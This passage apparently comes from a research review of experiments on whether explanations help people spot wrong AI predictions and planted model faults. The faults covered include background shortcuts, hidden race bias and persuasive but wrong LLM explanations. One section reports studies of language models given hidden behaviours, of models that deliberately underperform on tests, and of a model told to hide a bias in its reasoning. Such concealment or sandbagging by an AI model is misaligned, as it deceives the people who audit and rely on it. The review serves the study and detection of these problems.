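- GradCAM produces a heatmap of the areas that contributed to the prediction of an existing classifier.
- BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. Its heatmap displays that evidence.
- ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with prototypes, which are small patches from its training photographs.
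- ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the image contains a match.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct and how confident they were. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) put the same question to 60 people for each of two sets of photographs. Its method, also called EPIC, adds prototypes to an already trained classifier. The table shows the average share of predictions that participants accepted in each study, and the d′ calculated from these averages. The photographs came from either a collection of 200 bird species or ImageNet, which has a thousand varied categories.

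| Explanation | Photographs | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| EPIC | Birds | 61.1% | 70.6% | −0.26 |
| GradCAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |
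| EPIC | ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% | 0.22 |

In every row, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. With EPIC's explanations of birds, they accepted wrong predictions more often than correct ones. The true acceptance rates may be somewhat higher, because Borycki and colleagues discarded anyone who gave the same answer to all 20 questions, which would have removed people who accepted everything with the same confidence.

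Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, but a general tendency to agree with the computer would produce similar results. They could compare these acceptance rates only with chance (50%), because the class names were hidden and a group without explanations would have had nothing to judge.

The distinction task removes that tendency. Participants saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct, so chance was 25%. When the classifier was right about a bird, they succeeded 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When it was wrong, they succeeded 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

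Kim and colleagues also asked participants which class the model had predicted. With GradCAM, participants answered correctly 53.6% of the time when the model was wrong. The heatmaps evidently gave people some idea of what the model had chosen, but not of whether the choice was right. This helps explain the drop for GradCAM, since people who identify the model's choice and assume it is correct will do well only when the model is right.

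For BagNet, the same question comes close to testing whether people can read a faithful explanation. The model always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap, so participants only had to find the heatmap with the most red. They found it for 50.4% of the correct predictions about birds and 30.0% of the wrong ones. The heatmaps for the leading classes probably looked too similar to tell apart by eye.

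Prototypes caused a different difficulty, because participants couldn't see the resemblances that the model had calculated. They rated how much each prototype resembled the matching part of the photograph, and for ProtoTree their ratings had a correlation of just 0.06 with the model's scores. In another version, they looked for the first step in the tree that they disagreed with, and their accuracy of 52.8% was no better than chance. They did understand how a decision tree works, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple one correctly.

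Some of this may be due to how the researchers presented the prototypes. They left out most of ProtoPNet's numerical scores. For ProtoTree, they showed participants only the last two decisions and asked them to make those themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by class misrepresents the way many of these models work. It also argues that people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. These objections to the comparisons between prototype methods are reasonable, but they don't explain the similar results with heatmaps.

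### Comparisons with no explanation

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants judged whether a classifier had correctly labelled ImageNet photographs or photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. One group saw these without any explanation. Other groups also saw a GradCAM heatmap, an Extremal Perturbation heatmap, or the three training photographs of the predicted class that most resembled the image. A final group saw a heatmap from a separate program that highlights the most noticeable object and does not use the classifier.

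The table covers unaltered photographs, for which half the labels were wrong. Someone who guessed would accept 50% of both correct and wrong labels.

| Explanation | ImageNet: correct labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels accepted | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| GradCAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
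| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Nearest examples | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

On ImageNet, heatmaps made little difference to how many wrong labels people accepted. The heatmap that ignored the classifier did about as well as the two meant to explain it, so people seem to have gained little from information about the classifier itself. Nguyen and colleagues connect their results with an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues on faulty models, in which people relied heavily on the predicted labels rather than the heatmaps.

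Nearest examples may have helped on ImageNet, where d′ was 1.58 with them and 1.34 without an explanation. The difference is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Examples can expose a mistake by showing what the predicted class looks like. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, for instance, the examples showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked.

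For dogs, the examples often came from a breed almost identical to the true one. They made people more willing to accept labels but no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. With examples, the response bias c moved from −0.44 to −0.63, more than twice the standard error of the difference, while sensitivity d′ went from 0.47 to 0.39. Everyone, including the group without explanations, saw three training photographs of the predicted class before each question, so the experiment compares well-matched examples with random ones rather than with no examples.

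The difficulty of the photograph affected people's judgments more than the type of explanation did. Nguyen and colleagues called a photograph easy if the classifier was right and confident or wrong and unsure, and hard if it was right and unsure or wrong and confident. On easy ImageNet photographs, people accepted 21% of the wrong labels without an explanation and 11% with nearest examples. On hard photographs of dogs, they accepted 74% of the wrong labels without an explanation, 80% with GradCAM, 81% with nearest examples and 85% with Extremal Perturbation. Participants could see the classifier's confidence score, so these results partly measure how much they trusted it. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments.

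The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who used nearest examples averaged 76.7%, and the five who used GradCAM averaged 68.0%. Lay participants had averaged 76.1% with nearest examples and 72.6% with GradCAM, so knowing how the explanations worked brought no obvious benefit, although 11 people are too few to be sure. These experts also had no special knowledge of what was in the photographs, but subject knowledge may not be enough either. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports that half of the physicians surveyed trusted false AI diagnoses.

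The averages in that comparison include photographs that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. With these included, about two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Every group that judged dogs scored lower, between 56.7% and 61.7%.

Changing the share of wrong labels can reverse the ranking of the explanations. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the dog results to match how often the classifier is normally right, people shown nearest examples had the highest estimated accuracy, 82.9%. This was slightly above the 81.1% from automatically accepting any label with at least 50% confidence. But when half the labels were wrong, people shown nearest examples did slightly worse than people shown no explanation, and accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels.

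About 63% of the medium-difficulty ImageNet photographs that people shown nearest examples misjudged had debatable labels, so some apparent mistakes may have been reasonable judgments.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images and can explain their answers in prose. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the reader cannot see the image, as when a blind person asks about a photograph. In one example, a model answered that a photograph was taken at noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggested the sun was at its peak. The correct answer was afternoon, and the explanation left out the time on the clock, which would have settled the question.

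Participants read a question, an answer and an explanation, and marked the answer correct, incorrect or unsure. Each group of 30 people made 300 judgments, half of them about wrong answers. With only an explanation, they accepted 60.7% of the wrong answers and about 79% of the correct answers on one set of questions, which gives a d′ of 0.52 if "unsure" counts as not accepting. On another set, they accepted 55.3% of the wrong answers. The wrong answers came from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small model far behind current ones, so the rates may not apply to better models' mistakes. The participants were also sighted, and people who regularly depend on such descriptions may read them differently.

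Other groups saw a score for the explanation's quality. The score combined how strongly the explanation favoured the chosen answer over the alternatives with the share of its claims about the image that another model could confirm. On the first set of questions, false acceptance fell to 45.3% and d′ rose to about 1.0. False acceptance also fell, to 50.7%, in a control group that saw random scores. But this group accepted fewer correct answers too, and its d′ was 0.49, almost the same as with no score. Only the real score therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and about two-thirds of the fall in false acceptance could come from extra caution alone.

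In a supplementary experiment by He and colleagues, participants judged the answer alone, then saw the explanation and judged again. Across seven groups, 63% to 86% of judgments were "unsure" before the explanation, and 17% to 38% were afterward. The accuracy of the remaining judgments ranged from 47% to 67% before the explanation and from 55% to 64% after it. Explanations made people much more willing to commit to a judgment but did not consistently make them more accurate. However, the two accuracy ranges cover different sets of questions, because people may have left the hardest ones undecided at first.

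People can do better when they can check an explanation against its source. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about scanned documents. It first draws a box around part of the page, then reads its answer only from inside the box. In a test, 17 participants reliably distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The model's mistakes were relatively easy to see because the box usually missed the right text when the answer was wrong. On average, it covered 70% of the relevant area for correct answers and 13% for wrong ones. A box in the wrong place on a form is much easier to notice than a false detail about an unseen photograph, so this small study doesn't contradict the results of He and colleagues.

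### Questions about the explanation itself

A few newer experiments directly test what an explanation reveals. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people used explanations to work out where in a photograph a model had located a prototype. The correct answer is a fact about the model, so this task is closer to a test of faithfulness than the agreement task is. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 and 2.1 times higher with the new method than with two older ones. All the explanations were genuine, so the experiment gives no false acceptance rate.

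Borycki and colleagues also showed people explanations for the two classes that the model rated highest and asked which one it had chosen. Participants were right 55.0% of the time for birds and 56.8% for ImageNet, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a similar test of another prototype method, *LucidPPN* (2024), participants were right 67.9% of the time. But that test used only birds that the model had classified correctly, so participants could succeed by choosing the prototypes that looked most like the photograph, without learning anything about how the model makes mistakes.

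*ProDG* (2026) came closer to a recognition task by pairing a real explanation, based on the classes the model had responded to most strongly, with a spurious one based on randomly chosen classes. Participants chose the one that better matched the image, so they were still judging resemblance. If a model mistakes a gull for an albatross, the faithful explanation will show albatrosses, and a participant may reject it because the image shows a gull.

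Soundness is easier to judge when the image is visible. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) had 16 AI researchers and practitioners search a large collection of vision-language explanations for faults, such as claims that the image didn't support. Participants found more potential problems with an interactive display of automated quality scores than with a spreadsheet-style list. This is useful evidence about the search tool, but participants may have found more partly because they were more suspicious.

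## Experiments with planted faults

A model can predict well and still rely on something it shouldn't, such as the background of a photograph. People who check its predictions one at a time may never notice the problem. To test whether explanations reveal such faults, researchers build a known fault into a model, confirm that the model has it, show people its explanations, and ask whether they would use the model. In a variant, the model is sound and the researchers tamper with the explanation. In both designs the researchers know the right answer in advance, but most of these experiments ask people to judge the model, not the explanation.

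### Faulty image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breeds that a model had predicted, and one of three kinds of heatmap (Gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients). They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Besides a normal model, there were four faulty cases:

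- a model trained on randomly assigned labels
- a model whose last layer the researchers had reset to random values
- a normal model applied to breeds it had never learned
- a model trained on photographs in which each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for chihuahuas

Participants firmly rejected the first three, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. Anyone who knows dogs can spot those errors without a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the labels in a subject they know nothing about.

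The model that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the heatmaps, because participants saw photographs with the planted backgrounds, and on these such a model tends to give the right breed for the wrong reason. With SmoothGrad, the average rating was 3.77 for the normal model and 1.98 for the faulty one. With Gradient, the averages were 3.88 and 2.35. With Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty model slightly higher (3.05) than the normal one (2.81). Most participants said that the faulty model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. The conclusion that people relied on labels therefore fits the other faults better than this one. But every participant saw heatmaps, so the lower ratings may also be partly due to how odd the dogs looked pasted onto canyons and sand dunes.

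The researchers checked separately whether heatmaps could reveal such faults, using simpler models that told birds from dogs. One had learned from photographs of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, it still gave the matching answer 97% of the time, which confirmed the fault. Heatmaps from 15 methods resembled a reference map of the background's influence, with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. For another model, the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training photographs. Its heatmaps for the mislabelled photographs closely resembled those from a model trained on the correct labels, so they offered little help in finding the errors. Participants had nonetheless rejected the model trained on random labels, so people can detect a fault without help from the explanation.

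*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment, which added a group that saw only the predictions. It used three spurious cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background), which predicted the label in the training data but had no real connection to it. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes, and counted how often the model switched to the class that went with the cue. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

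The 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same kind of five-point scale. The researchers warned only one of the two groups that there might be spurious cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and others saw TCAV scores. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as "has a tag", which the user defines with example images. The table shows the median ratings.

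| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned TCAV group gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when users don't know what to look for. Judging by the medians, that conclusion may be slightly too strong. People who saw only predictions rated the faulty model at least as highly as the normal one, while those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it a point lower, even without a warning. These explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. For TCAV, the warning lowered the ratings of both models by a point, so it seems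 to have made people more cautious rather than better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

The heatmaps caused part of the difficulty. The researchers compared SmoothGrad heatmaps of tagged dog photographs with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.76 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 for models that did not, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence of whether the model used it. A tester who rejected every model with a highlighted tag would reject many that did not rely on it.

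On dog photographs without the tag, SmoothGrad heatmaps from faulty and normal models had a similarity of 0.41, which is fairly low by the paper's guide. The heatmaps differed, but someone inspecting a single model has no normal version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It also compares explanations from faulty and normal models, so it measures how much information the explanations contain, which may be more than a person could get from one model alone.

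### Data scientists and altered charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested data scientists on faults they often meet at work. Eleven employees of a large technology company explored a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts display the model itself. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

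The researchers planted four faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. This produced a sharp peak at age 38 in the charts, which four of the 11 participants questioned. Three noticed that two education features contained the same information, three objected to arbitrary groupings of working hours, and one spotted that a single type of employer appeared under several names. Overall, participants made 11 of 44 possible finds, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as one. They did better on two broader problems. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

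Some participants saw evidence of the fault but dismissed it. One said of the peak at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test and the model used the same corrupted data, so their agreement did not rule out a fault. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

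Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, this time planting the fault in the explanation. Half saw the normal charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This is closer to a recognition task, because only one group had correct explanations.

People who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were. They had some sense that something was wrong but blamed the model, when only the explanations had changed. The alteration also did not significantly affect how often they voiced suspicions or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across all the groups, about two-thirds of participants gave the model a favourable deployment rating. The survey recorded ratings and comments but not whether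 participants judged the charts to be correct, so it gives no false acceptance rate.

Many participants did not know what the charts showed, so they could not have checked them properly. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on the charts for individual predictions, and 1.9% did so for the charts of the whole model. About half completely misunderstood the axes. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

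### Explanations that hide the use of race and gender

Researchers can also write an explanation that conceals a fault while predicting the model's outputs almost perfectly. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) did this with a model for bail decisions, which predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. The researchers asked 47 law students which facts such a model should and should not use. The facts students most often wanted were previous jail terms and missed court dates, and those they most often ruled out were race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

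They wrote three sets of if-then rules to explain the model, all with high fidelity, meaning that the rules nearly always gave the same output as the model. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw one of these explanations or the model's own rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy |
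|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

High fidelity did not prevent this, because it only requires the explanation's outputs to match the model's. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example in which two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model outputs 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, although it shouldn't use x₂. An explanation that gives the rule x₁ ≥ 0 matches every output but names the wrong feature. Real features are seldom identical, but a combination of permitted facts can correlate with race so closely that an explanation based on them predicts the model well and is still unfaithful.

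Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The students may have been unusually alert to race and gender because they had already said which facts the model should avoid. Six other students could explore several explanations, including ones that compared the model's predictions for different races, and only one of the six trusted the model.

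An explanation can hide a fault without misstating the model's reasons. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass. The 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores.

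All the added information was accurate, but none of it showed which features the model used. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide the pattern. The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule. The groups' fairness ratings differed significantly only on race, where the group with the least information rated the model lowest.

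Explanations that address fairness directly may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested them on parole decisions and found that they improved fairness, as its title states. The researchers simulated both the AI's advice and the explanations because they couldn't rule out other biases in a real model. This gave them control over the planted bias, though people may respond differently to advice from a capable system.

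### Uninformative explanations and missed evidence

People may accept a faulty model either because the explanation contains no evidence of the fault or because they overlook or misunderstand the evidence. A better explanation method could fix the first problem, while the second calls for clearer presentation or better-trained readers.

To tell these apart, researchers need a control group that can see the fault directly. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, this group was the students who read the model's own rules. Nearly all of them rejected the model, so law students could recognise the fault when they saw it. The explanation that included race and gender produced almost the same result, so explanations don't simply make people more trusting. The high trust produced by the other two explanations must therefore come mostly from what they left out.

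Suppose 80% of people recommend a faulty model after reading its explanation, and 75% still recommend it after reading its actual rules (these figures are invented). The explanation may be poor, but replacing it would hardly help, because most people either don't notice the fault in the rules or don't mind it. If instead only 10% recommend the model after reading the rules, the researchers should check whether the explanation included the fault. If it did, people missed it, perhaps because of how the explanation presented it.

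Nobody can read an image classifier's rules in this way, but the control group could instead see an ideal heatmap that highlights only the planted cue, with a note on what it means. Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 experiment had no such group. Its heatmaps probably contained evidence of the background fault, and most participants noticed something unexpected, so those who still recommended the model seem to have discounted it. They may not have realised that a classifier that relies on backgrounds will fail when the backgrounds are different.

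A full test would also include the two usual controls, a group that gets no explanations and a version without the planted fault. None of the main experiments had all three controls.

| Experiment | Group without explanations | Group shown the fault openly | Fault-free version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues (2020) | No | No | Normal model |
| Adebayo and colleagues (2022) | Yes | No, but some had a warning | Normal model |
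| Kaur and colleagues, survey | No | No | Correct charts |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | No | Yes | No |
| Correll and colleagues | Nearly: profile, prediction and developer | No | No |

Correll and colleagues showed that irrelevant detail makes people more trusting, but did not show how many would have rejected the model if they had known its rule. Lakkaraju and Bastani did not test a fair model, so some of the students who rejected the biased one might have rejected any model for bail decisions.

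A deployment rating also doesn't show whether people found the planted fault, so some researchers ask them to locate it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses image classifiers that base their predictions on a list of concepts and has computer science students mark the concepts that look spurious. Researchers can then compare the marks with the known fault.

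### Faults planted in language models

Researchers now plant faults in language models too, but AI systems often do the searching. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a country, that the models do not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with tools, some of which examine the model's internal workings. Several tools that performed well in isolation did not help the agent. The agent may have missed evidence, as people can, by failing to use clues in the tools' output. It did best with tools that question the model without examining its internal workings.

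Confirming that the fault exists matters here as well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models before using them. A model passed if it showed its hidden behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, and if an investigator finds nothing in one of the other six, the fault may have been too weak to find.

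An auditor can also find nearly every planted fault and still be unreliable. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in the outputs of 32 medical prediction models. It found them in 96% of runs, but the researchers' checks against the prediction models did not confirm many of the other problems it reported.

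*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used human investigators and penalized false alarms. One team of three or four people prepared five language models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. Another team of similar size tried to identify the underperforming models. To win outright, the investigators had to be at least 90% confident about every underperforming model and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was underperforming. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow. The investigators were specialists with a set of detection techniques, so the game tests a team and its tools rather than whether a reader can spot a fault in an explanation.

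*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a study closer to ordinary use of explanations. Participants spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles by topic, using a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features. They looked for features linked to the model's mistakes. The researchers had not planted a fault, so they had no known correct answer from which to calculate a detection rate.

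*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) instructed a language model to let a particular factor influence its loan decisions. In one version the model had to conceal the factor in its written reasoning, and in the other it had to discuss the factor openly. An automated system then looked for the bias. The design would also work well with people reading both versions. Those who approved the model only when it concealed the bias would have been misled by the explanation, while those who approved it even when it stated the bias would have missed or dismissed the evidence.

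As with planted errors in explanations, results from planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually implant these behaviours with narrow additional training, and that results can vary considerably with the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models in their collection trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour.

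## Experiments with persuasive but wrong written explanations

A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and a reader who doesn't know the subject may have little besides fluency to judge by. Since 2023, several experiments have measured how often people accept explanations for wrong answers. As in the experiments with images, participants in most of them judge whether the answer is right. The best-known experiments used models that are weak by the standards of 2026, such as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice, so the rates below could be too high or too low for current systems.

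### Fact-checking with right and wrong explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool other readers. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit. There were five groups of 16 people:

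- One saw only the claims.
- One also saw ten paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia.
- One saw ChatGPT's verdict on each claim, with a short explanation based on those paragraphs.
- One saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.
- One saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 74% with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs, but people took about one minute per claim with the former and two and a half with the latter. The explanation was the better aid when judged by accuracy and speed.

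ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people's judgments matched the verdict when it was right and when it was wrong. Three of the groups never saw the verdict, so their judgments matched it either by coincidence or because the same evidence led them to the same conclusion. The values of d′ and c come from these averages.

| What participants saw | Matched a right verdict | Matched a wrong verdict | d′ | c |
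|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who saw the single explanation agreed with it 65% of the time, compared with 51% for people who saw only the claim. Their sensitivity (d′) didn't fall, and was probably higher than without help. The main change was that they agreed with ChatGPT much more readily (c), whether it was right or wrong. Each group made only about 70 judgments of claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so a difference between two values of d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, which makes the four kinds of help hard to rank by sensitivity. But the differences in c between the single explanation and the groups that saw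 no single verdict are several times their standard error.

Showing people explanations both for and against the claim reduced their agreement with wrong verdicts from 65% to 44%. Si and colleagues say this reduced overreliance, but people did somewhat worse when the single explanation would have been right. The signal detection measure d′ was almost the same with one explanation as with two, so the second explanation mostly made people more cautious. The acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues reported for two-sided explanations follow the same pattern.

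Seeing explanations for and against a claim doesn't settle whether it is true for a reader who can't check the facts. For example, participants saw a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. ChatGPT wrote in its supporting explanation that he ranks third, and in its opposing one it correctly put him fifth. It cited Wikipedia in both, and some participants believed the wrong one. In about 42% of the comments that Si and colleagues analysed from this group, people said they chose the more convincing side. In another 27%, both explanations gave the same answer, so people adopted it.

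At the rates in the table, people judge correctly more often with the single explanation than with the paragraphs only if more than about 70% of ChatGPT's verdicts are right. Its accuracy was a little above that in this experiment because it had the retrieved paragraphs. Without them, it was right about 59.5% of the time.

Si and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if its verdict was correct, regardless of its reasoning. Some explanations with correct verdicts had poor reasoning, and people who rejected a correct verdict gave this as their reason in a quarter of their comments. Although these people misjudged the claim, their criticism of the explanation may have been valid.

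### What reasons add to a verdict

No group in that experiment saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so people may have been following the verdict and ignoring the reasons. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, compared verdicts with and without reasons. Their 1,192 participants each rated how true 20 statements were, from 1 to 5, read an AI system's feedback and could then change the rating. About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. Some participants received only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also received a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive, which participants learned only at the end. The procedure mentions no time limit.

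The researchers prepared one honest and one deceptive explanation for each statement and checked that the two sets did not differ in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity. Any difference in their effects is therefore unlikely to come from those features.

Deceptive verdicts given without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding deceptive reasons increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, less than half the effect of the verdicts alone.

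Danry and colleagues analysed changes in belief, which give neither a false acceptance rate nor a d′. They report that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The paper's title is based on this comparison, which the team had not preregistered. The comparison may overstate how convincing the deceptive explanations were. Someone who already believes a true headline can raise their rating only slightly towards 5 but can lower it a long way towards 1, so deceptive explanations could cause larger changes even if people found both kinds equally convincing.

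The researchers classed an explanation as logically invalid if the verdict would not follow even if its claims were true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when a deceptive explanation was invalid. (The paper describes this as an increase in one sentence, but the coefficient is negative and the conclusion describes a decrease.) For true headlines, a deceptive explanation argues that the headline is false, so an invalid one should leave belief higher. The estimate was instead −0.31, which could be due to chance. The experiment therefore only partly supports the idea that people notice when reasons fail to support a verdict.

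Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation, though nobody tested their knowledge.

One of the paper's examples also has the wrong label. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The error may affect only this example, and the results above concern headlines, but a participant who knew the real colour would have lost marks for a correct answer.

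Explanations can also help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When participants saw only the AI's prediction, they agreed with 62.5% of correct predictions and found the right answer after 27.5% of incorrect ones. Adding a language model's explanation raised these figures to 89.2% and 47.5%, and raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. Explanations written by experts raised the first two figures less, to 68.3% and 36.2%.

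A general increase in acceptance cannot produce this result, because people who agreed with the AI more often would recover from fewer of its mistakes. The exact false acceptance rate is uncertain, since someone can reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one, but it was at most 52.5% with the language model's explanation.

The results may differ from those of the fact-checking experiment because an LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can compare each step of an explanation with the text. To check the claim that Torre ranks third, a reader has to know his record or look it up. This is a guess, since the two experiments also used different models and participants.

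### Length and wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the form of an explanation affects people's confidence. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants had no time limit, and the pay rate implies that they took roughly a minute or less per question.

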